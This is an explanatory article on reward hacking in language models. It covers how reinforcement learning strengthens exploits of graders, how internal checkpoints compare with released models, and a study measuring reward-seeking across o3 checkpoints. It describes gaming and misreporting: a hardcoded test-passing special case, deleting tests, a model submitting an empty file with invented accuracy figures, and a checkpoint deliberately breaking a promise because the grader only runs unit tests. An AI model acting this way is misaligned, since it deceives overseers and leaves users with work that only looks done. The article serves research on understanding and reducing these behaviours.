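# Reward hacking before and after release: why internal versions of AI models exploit their graders more than public ones

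## What is being compared: checkpoints, internal models and public releases

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designer did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use this method to teach language models to program, do mathematics and operate computers. In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST wrote that developers began to run into reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

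A developer saves many versions of a model before releasing one to the public. There are reasons to expect that some of the unreleased versions exploit their graders more often than the released version does, mainly because the developer has not finished training them to behave well. Whether they do, and by how much, depends a good deal on which two versions one compares.

### An exploit in two lines of code

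Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a function that returns the number of days in a month. The function has a bug: it returns 28 for every February. Three tests decide whether the repair works. They call the function for February 1900, February 2023 and February 2024, and they expect 28, 28 and 29. A proper repair adds the leap-year rule, under which a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, unless 100 divides it and 400 does not. The model could also add this:

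```
if month == 2 and year == 2024:
    return 29
```

All three tests pass, but the function is still wrong for every leap year, including 2028. Both repairs get the same score, so training on the score alone would strengthen either one.

Each such act is called an exploit, and whatever does the scoring is called the grader. In this example the grader is a few tests, but elsewhere it is a larger program or a second language model that reads the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, describes how developers build tasks of this kind in bulk. They take a bug report from a public software project together with the fix that programmers later made, restore the project to its state before the fix, and hold back tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. They then score the model by running those hidden tests on its finished work. Known exploits include deleting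 or changing tests, writing code for particular test inputs, as above, and making the program exit early with a signal of success. The study concentrates on another exploit, in which the model looks up the official fix and copies it. The model can do this if whoever prepared the task left the project's later history in the folder.

The definition depends on the designer's intention, so a model that simply misread its instructions may still have found an exploit. NIST argues that a test result should be judged by whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The word "reward" is also used loosely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by an independent testing organisation and early public evidence about OpenAI's model o3, points out that a model under test receives no reward for its score. Cheating on a test is evidence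 of a habit that the model probably picked up in training. Most figures for public models come from such tests, while some figures for unreleased versions come from the training itself, so the two do not measure quite the same thing.

### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of the answers an assistant should give, which it learns to imitate. Capabilities training comes next, using reinforcement learning to improve the model at tasks such as coding and mathematics. It strengthens behaviour that scores well on graders like the tests above, so it can reward an exploit. Alignment training aims at honest, safe and intended behaviour. It may also use reinforcement learning, with graders that score conduct instead of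 success at the task.

During training, engineers save checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model as it was at that point in training. Towards the end, the developer tests several candidate versions and chooses one to release. It publishes a system card with the release, a document describing the model's tests and known faults.

By then, company staff have often been using the model for some time, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 records "substantial internal use" of snapshots before the June release, and Anthropic also gave snapshots to outside pilot users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes separate protections for internal development and deployment, including stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints.

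The stages of training are less clearly ordered in practice than in outline, and developers publish little about their order. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied a portion of o3's capabilities training that did come before any safety or alignment training. Anthropic seems to mix the two. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes reinforcement learning that included coding, computer-use and alignment tasks, so that run may have had no point "before alignment training".

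The order of conduct training and reinforcement learning can matter. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, through three stages of character training, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by exploits. The researchers then tested the model on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only an exploit could pass. The earlier character training did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers chose exploitable tasks on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in commercial training, but it does show that the effects of conduct training do not always last through later training.

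### Comparisons that go under one name

"Internal versus deployed" can refer to an earlier and a later checkpoint of one training run. This is the cleanest comparison, since the two differ only in the training between them. There are few public examples. METR found that an earlier version of o3 exploited its graders in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It saw similar results on the version OpenAI deployed, which is evidence against a large gap between the two. Anthropic reports that pilot users of Claude Mythos 5 complained more about earlier versions breaking their explicit constraints, but these complaints were informal, and breaking a user's constraint is not the same as exploiting a grader.

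A narrower comparison is between a checkpoint from before alignment training and the finished model. OpenAI made this comparison for o3 using tests of general misconduct, and the results were mixed. In a scenario that pressed the model to falsify a log, the share of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late capabilities checkpoint to 0.7% in the deployed model. In a scenario that tested for deliberate underperformance, the share rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Neither behavior is reward hacking in the strict sense, and any other training between the two versions may have contributed to both changes.

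Developers also keep research variants. A "helpful-only" version of a Claude model has had less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and testers use it to find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. In a simulated campaign to suppress votes, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the success criteria, whereas Anthropic reports that fully trained versions refuse such work essentially from the first turn. This difference is in willingness to do harm on request, and it does not show whether the helpful-only version would write an honest leap-year rule.

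Sometimes the "internal model" is one that the company has not released in any form, and people compare it with a different, public model. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post from September 2026, cites an unreleased OpenAI model that was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as possible evidence about the public GPT-6 Astra. The post describes the link between the two as speculative. Without knowing whether the two models were trained from the same base model, one cannot separate the effect of alignment training from differences in size, data or anything else.

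Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one set of weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model, so the difference between them does not come from training. Fable 5 is the version for general use. Separate programs called classifiers check its traffic for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and when one flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions also share one model.

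Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1 can mislead in either direction. In one test of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, where attackers had hidden malicious instructions in the data, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In its broad audit of conduct, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 with its safeguards slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether training removed an exploit, which requires comparing versions from within one training run.

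### Why the worst checkpoint may lie in the middle

Even within one training run, an earlier checkpoint does not necessarily hack more than a later one. At the start of capabilities training, a model may rarely exploit its graders because it has not yet found ways to do so or lacks the skill to use them. As training continues, successful exploits earn reward and become more likely. Later training in conduct makes them less likely. If this is right, the rate of exploitation rises through capabilities training, peaks near its end and falls before release, so a checkpoint from the first days could exploit its graders as rarely as the public model does.

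This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is narrower than the claim. The closest match comes from *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a research-forum post about o3. In an artificial task, a late checkpoint of o3's capabilities training followed a hint about the reward, against its instructions, more often than either an early checkpoint or the production model did. Reward-seeking (conditioning behaviour on what the model believes the grader rewards) therefore rose and then fell, but this result doesn't show the same pattern for exploits of a real coding grader.

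The fall may also be temporary. A reader of the post quotes OpenAI's remark that safety-trained models reasoned more about the reward process after further capabilities training, which OpenAI had not studied in depth. The reader tentatively concludes that safety training undoes the drive towards reward, or at least masks it, and that more reinforcement learning probably brings it back.

Counts of successful reward hacking during training do not show the increase. Anthropic sampled episodes at every step of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning and looked for cheating that earned reward. The rate was "roughly stable throughout", at about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks. OpenAI reports that observed successful reward hacking by o3 stayed very low over the part of training when the model's reasoning about graders and oversight increased.

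These counts weaken the simple version of the hypothesis but don't settle it. A count of rewarded exploits depends on how many exploitable flaws the developer has left in the training tasks and on how many exploits its detectors catch. Attempts were far more common than successes in Mythos 5.1's training. On tasks that it shared with other recent Claude models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly a fifth of episodes. A model could therefore become more inclined to exploit while its successes stayed flat because the tasks had too few flaws. Mixing the training stages might also keep the count flat, since running conduct tasks alongside coding tasks leaves no separate phase in which exploits build up unopposed. It is also possible that exploitation did not increase during that run.

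People outside the companies seldom see a model partway through training. Unless a system card states otherwise, Anthropic's results describe the final snapshot, so readers learn at most how often the finished model still exploits its graders on a given set of tasks. Before publishing the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, check the draft against internal discussions. The review noted that the alignment assessment covers the model "as released" and does not describe every problem staff found and fixed during development.

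Anthropic's review of training data is the partial exception. For Mythos 5, the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. In some, the model recovered reference solutions from a project's history, and in others it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic does not report how often these behaviours occurred, so readers cannot tell whether they became more or less common during training.

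## How reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit

An exploit such as the special case for February 2024 spreads further during training the more often the model tries it and the fewer sound solutions also earn the reward.

### One step of training

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the leap-year repair. One adds the proper rule, one adds the special case for February 2024, and six fail at least one test. The grader gives the two passing attempts a score of 1 and the failures a score of 0. The training software subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt's "advantage", which is about +1.6 for each passing attempt and about −0.5 for each failure. The software then adjusts the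 model's weights to make text from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and text from the others less likely.

A correct solution and an exploit receive the same advantage in training if the grader accepts both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides a model's responses into correct ones, exploits and rejected ones, and shows that the expected reward depends only on the combined probability of correct responses and exploits. A model could therefore improve its score while producing fewer correct solutions, provided that its exploits increased by more. The paper also proves that it is impossible to tell from the grader's verdicts which accepted answers are exploits, because the training record would look the same whichever of them were correct. Identifying the exploits requires other information, such as what a person learns by reading the code.

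A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but a model can still learn to exploit those that remain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training on medical and science questions, where an AI model graded the answers against a list of criteria, and compares that grader's scores with those from a panel of reference judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on 92% of judgments instead of 76–82%, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

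### Many steps: a simple model

To see what happens over many steps, sort the possible attempts at one task into kinds of behaviour. Behaviour i starts with a share p_i of all attempts and earns a reward r_i. After t updates, its share is proportional to:

```
p_i × exp(η × r_i × t)
```

Here η sets the size of each update. Dividing by the total for all behaviours makes the shares add up to 100%.

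Suppose 5% of attempts are sound solutions, 1% are exploits and 94% are failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so training multiplies the weight of both kinds of passing attempt by a growth factor, exp(ηt), and leaves the weight of failures unchanged. When the growth factor reaches 10, the weights of sound solutions, exploits and failures are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.94. Their total is 1.54, so exploits make up 0.1/1.54, or 6.5%, of attempts. The table continues the calculation and adds a harder task, on which only 0.1% of attempts are initially sound.

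| Growth factor | Sound, easier task | Exploits, easier task | Sound, harder task | Exploits, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 32.5% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 14.4% | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| 1,000 | 82.0% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 83.4% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

On the easier task, the score rises from 6% towards 100%, and exploits rise from 1% to about 17% of attempts. On the harder task, the score also approaches 100%, but exploits reach about 91% of attempts. Both training runs would look successful to a developer who checked only the score.

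On the easier task, exploits make up one in six passing attempts at both the start and the end of training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) prove in *Wrong the Same Way* that this share stays constant under any multiplicative update of this kind. Such training removes failures but keeps the mixture of passing answers the same. A later checkpoint can therefore exploit its grader 17 times as often as an early one because it fails less, without being any more likely to produce an exploit rather than a sound solution when it passes. Exploits then increase as a share of all attempts but not as a share of passing attempts.

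### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every task, so an update on one changes behaviour on others. Li and colleagues tested this effect by training a very small network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one.

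Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the universal wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points on average, while the share of one-problem answers still fell. This happens because training on a problem where an answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on a problem where it is rejected makes it less likely on every problem. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer made a difference.

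By this reasoning, the special case for February 2024 should spread less readily than a trick that might work on thousands of coding tasks, such as making the program exit early with a success signal. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies exploits. They have not tested the idea on a full-sized language model.

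Ordinary gradient training also departs from the formula within a single task. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the more common one tends to grow faster. This would widen both the five-to-one majority of sound solutions on the easier task and the ten-to-one majority of exploits on the harder task. Moya and colleagues identify a similar feedback in their general condition for exploits to take a growing share of accepted answers. The more exploits those answers already include, the more strongly the reward pushes towards exploits. An opposing effect can outweigh this feedback if the changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour correct answers over exploits.

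The formula also leaves out changes in skill. Under the formula, a behaviour that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, but a real model can learn to do things it could not do before. As it gets better at programming, it finds more sound solutions, and as it gets better at reading test files, it may find exploits that were previously beyond it. The formula does not predict which of these skills will improve faster.

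### Finding an exploit in the first place

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model has tried. If a model has a 0.1% chance of using an exploit on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once is about 6% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.999^64) and about 63% in 1,000. An exploit that works on many tasks has many more chances to appear than one that works on a single task.

The grader must also accept the trick. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which trick a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each trick by how often the grader accepted it. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with AI judges as graders. Some of these judges accept worthless answers as correct, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced these on its own (19 in 174,760 responses),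 so the researchers first fine-tuned it on varying amounts of 14 kinds of worthless answer.

In each of the 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the first trick to do so was the one with the highest product of two rates, how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In three control runs without planted examples, no trick took hold within 300 steps. A list of a grader's flaws is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn unless one also knows what the model tends to try.

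Rarity gives only limited protection, however. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7%, still climbing, when the run ended at step 100. The company concludes that rare exploits take longer to emerge but are not safe. This is compatible with the control runs of Lyu and colleagues, in which the tricks were initially more than ten times rarer than "Tuesday" and the judges did not accept all of them.

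### Why hard tasks favour exploits

One reason training strengthens exploits more on hard tasks is that they compete with sound solutions for the reward, as in the worked example, and hard tasks have few sound solutions. Another is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If half of the attempts in a group pass, each passing attempt is only a little better than average. A lone pass among seven failures gets a much larger advantage, so if that pass is an exploit, training strengthens it sharply.

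Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which their model solved once or twice in eight tries, with easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. An accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. In runs with planted tricks, exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 on hard problems and none of 12 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

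Prime Intellect found that a model could also learn an exploit faster when its task was too easy. In a second experiment, its model wrote short texts to a list of requirements, again with a hidden reward for one word. When the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, it almost never did, and the hidden word appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest requirement counted, the model met it from the start, and the word took 47 steps to appear in half of the texts. With seven requirements, which the model could improve on gradually, it took 77. The hidden word earned reward on top of the task score, but under a pass-or-fail grader, an exploit adds nothing once the model already solves the task. This may be why Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems.

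Task difficulty also affects how often models exploit after training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models standard and harder versions of the same multi-step computer tasks, with the same shortcuts available in both. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. All 13 models exploited more often on the harder versions. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to be statistically significant by itself. A developer that tests a model only on tasks that are easy for it could therefore underestimate how often it exploits.

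### Predicting when exploits take over

These influences interact, so it is hard to work out by hand when an exploit will take over a training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator to predict this. They first did 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but did not show it the function. The model could get full reward by writing its own easy version of the function and a solution that passed it.

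For each problem, the simulator tracks just three probabilities instead of the model's billions of weights: a correct answer, an exploit, and anything else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of attempts, finds which scored above their group's average, and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems. It resembles the simple model above but adds the influence between tasks, estimated from real runs.

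The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight training set-ups for the larger one. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the eight set-ups was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five more was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One set-up had a simulator error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold before training ended. Excluding it raises the simulator's average error to about 13%.

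The starting rate of exploits did not determine the onset, since one model that exploited more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than another that started lower. More attempts per problem made the onset earlier, as one would expect if the timing depends mainly on how soon the model discovers the exploit. Putting easy problems first also made it earlier, perhaps because the hard problems then come together at the end, when there are few correct answers to reinforce instead of the exploit. Two developers could therefore start from the same model, use the same tasks and flawed grader, and still produce checkpoints that exploit at very different rates.

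EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Each problem included hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The group trained versions with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and varied the set-up many times. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

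The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. EleutherAI suspects the learning was slow because Qwen is less prone to carry the habit over to new problems.

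That cannot be the whole explanation, since Deng and colleagues saw models from the same family learn to hack in a few hundred steps. The flaws themselves may explain the difference. In Deng's runs, one trick worked on every problem, and a model could stumble on it just by writing its own tests. EleutherAI spread 26 kinds of flaw over its problems, so a trick that earned reward on one problem often failed on the next. The small multiplication network behaved the same way, but nobody has tested this explanation on the two sets of coding problems. In any case, a model may not learn to exploit a flawed grader within a realistic amount of training.

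### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Thaman compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share a base model and pretraining data. This is close to comparing two checkpoints of one commercial model, which outsiders seldom get to do. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%) do not overlap. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the checking program, worked out that the program would never load the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

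V3 and R1-Zero differ in all their training after the base model, so Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association and not as a clean test of reinforcement learning. The breakdown by task type deserves less weight than the totals because it lists rates as low as 0.4% for V3, when a single exploit in the number of runs Thaman describes would be about 1%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of downloadable models in eight situations that invited an exploit. In each pair, the developer had trained the second model from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one situation, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty, and the model could pass a loose check by inventing a summary for it. In another, the model could reach a sales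 quota by recording an invalid sale.

In all four pairs, the later model exploited 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models. Exploits rose by an average of 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, which fits with these models' reinforcement learning having included coding problems. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit anything. As in the worked example, a model can exploit more because it fails less often, even if it doesn't prefer exploits.

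The paper's abstract also mentions a weakly positive effect of "RL reasoning budget", which means how long finished models reasoned while answering, not how much reinforcement learning they received. All six models exploited more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one situation in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. The result does not show whether further training would raise the exploit rate.

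Both studies tested DeepSeek models. On Thaman's tasks, reward hacking was more than twenty times higher in R1-Zero than in V3, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found it 56% higher in R1, a different model from R1-Zero, than in V3. The size of the increase evidently depends on the model and the test, and neither number would apply to another company's checkpoints.

The closest public before-and-after comparison for a leading commercial model is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the base model, fresh from pretraining, and the final model continue from there. The final model showed the largest increases in "task cheating", which includes reward hacking, and "overeagerness", meaning excessive action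 on the model's own initiative. Deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

The way the transcripts were selected does not easily explain the pattern. They came from the trained model's own lapses, which should have raised its rate of misbehaviour above the base model's in every category, but in two categories the rate fell. Anthropic adds that the earlier part of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour for the base model to continue, and that it is hard to define how a base model naturally behaves in such settings. In some cases, staff searched the training data for phrases or commands typical of the misbehaviour and found examples that had reinforced closely related actions, which is how exploits would grow under the update model.

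The final model had also been through alignment training, so the comparison shows only the net effect of everything after pretraining. On these transcripts, alignment training did not bring task cheating back down to the base model's level.

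## Reward-seeking across the training of OpenAI's o3

Counts of exploits before and after reinforcement learning do not explain why a model exploits. It may have learned particular tricks that earned reward, or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for the second possibility. It examined four checkpoints of o3 from a run of capabilities training that included no safety training. Over that run, o3 became more likely to do what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it also believed that users or OpenAI wanted the opposite.

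### Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking

Suppose two models both repair the leap-year function by adding a special case for February 2024. The first does so out of habit, because special cases often earned reward in training. The second is a reward-seeker, and does so because it has worked out that the tests check only one leap year. If both then learn that a hidden test also covers 2028, the first may still add its special case, but the second will write the proper rule instead of hacking.

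Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, that neither tendency implies the other. A model could learn to mark every difficult test as "skip" without considering who scores its work. The researchers still expect most models with sophisticated and varied exploits to be reward-seekers. They count a model as a reward-seeker whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

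Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually looks like good behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker acts the same way as a model that follows the developer's intentions. Their behaviour differs only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

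### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The study's method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, creates that disagreement artificially. The researchers began with three choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct. A programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a loop, put text in double or single quotes, and write code that catches errors or stops at the first one.

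They then chose four "authorities" whose standards might apply to these matters: the automated grader in OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the developers who use language models, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. EU law was a control, since a model has little reason to think about it when writing a short program.

For each authority and each style, a language model wrote roughly 4,600 fictional documents (about 10 million tokens, or word fragments) set in a world where that authority wants that style. In one, an engineer reviews a colleague's code on video and explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. Another is the transcript of a staff meeting about a company-wide order to use double quotes. The documents describe what the authorities want but never show an AI model complying, because a model trained on such scenes might copy them.

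One copy of a checkpoint trains on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. A second copy trains on the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks, with nothing in the prompt about either preference, and the researchers record how often each copy uses comprehensions. If R is that rate, the measure is:

```
gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops)
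    − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

A positive gap means the model favors the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The logit, or log-odds, matters when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and can't move much further. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11. The researchers smooth the rates slightly to avoid infinite values, so a style that never appears counts as a little above 0%.

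The documents must contrast two authorities. In early experiments the researchers used documents about one authority at a time, and what they call belief transfer made the results useless. They had trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, so it adopted comprehensions. It would have changed its style whichever authority the documents described. A model that cares only about users could also adopt a style its grader rewards, because it assumes users like that style too. Documents in which users want the opposite rule out that inference.

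### Testing the method on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance whose preferences o3 follows, so the researchers first tested the method on models with known preferences. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when those preferences were swapped.

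On three other kinds of coding test, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b. Training had moved the gap in the right direction but not past zero, which suggests that the gap is better for comparing two versions of a model than for judging one version alone. If the documents about the grader happened to be more convincing than those about users, every version's gap would be too high. But the same documents went into every o3 checkpoint, so they are less likely to explain a change between checkpoints.

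### The trend across four checkpoints

The researchers fine-tuned 36 models from each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, for a total of 144. The earliest and latest checkpoints had appeared in the two organisations' previous work on anti-scheming training. Each fine-tuned model took 14 coding tests. One had 100 short Python problems, and another had 133 practice exercises that the model solved as an agent. Most of the others placed a small coding job inside a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

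Averaged over the 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three other authorities. Højmark and colleagues estimate the probability of each increase at 1.000 (rounded). Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (0.98). Training therefore seems to have made o3 more sensitive to its grader in particular, not just more responsive to any wishes it had read about.

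These probabilities account for the limited number of samples but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers fine-tuned only one model for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within four points of each other. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation may be larger.

The trend also varied by test. On the short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, the probability of an increase was at least 0.99 against every other authority. On a set of ethical dilemmas, it was 1.000 against EU law but only 0.17 against users, so the gap with users more likely shrank. On the agentic exercises, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The researchers do not know why. These tests may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may be less likely to recall the documents while taking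 them. The weak result on the agentic exercises limits what the study can explain about reward hacking, because those exercises are closer than the short problems to the work in which coding agents exploit their graders.

A late checkpoint could also show a larger gap for reasons unrelated to its goals. The late checkpoint did mention the documents' contents more often in its reasoning. On the ten tests added for o3, among the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning, the share with such mentions rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When the researchers kept only samples in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference, the probability that the gap had increased stayed at 0.997 or above, but very few samples from the early checkpoint remained. The gap also increased among samples with reasoning of similar length, and all four checkpoints were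 about equally good at answering direct questions about what the grader wanted. Another possible explanation is that as o3 became a better programmer, it may have come to associate coding style with graders more than with users. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

### Breaking a promise when the grader rewards it

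Because the choice of quotation marks is harmless, the researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while its leadership insists that a model admit when it cannot finish honestly. The other set swaps these preferences. The test then puts the model in a similar position by giving it a coding task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needs, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

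Højmark and colleagues report how often each copy made the promise and then broke it. The log-odds gaps in the table were calculated for this report from their rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a gap of 4.2. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion. At the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high.

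The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach that copy to break promises. Nearly all of the difference came from the other copy, which mostly kept its promises after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent for the model in general. That effect cannot explain the late checkpoint's 78-point difference, because the documents for both copies covered honesty and completion equally.

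In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It then considers whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concludes that the grader only runs unit tests, and decides to make the promise and break it.

A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The model's beliefs about the grader made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. All these results come from a single training run of one model, and the tasks were mostly short.

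### Training a model to hack makes it more reward-seeking

The study also links reward-seeking to reward hacking. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files. Both learned to edit the files. Højmark and colleagues then measured reward-seeking in these models the same way as in o3, using documents that did not mention any exploit.

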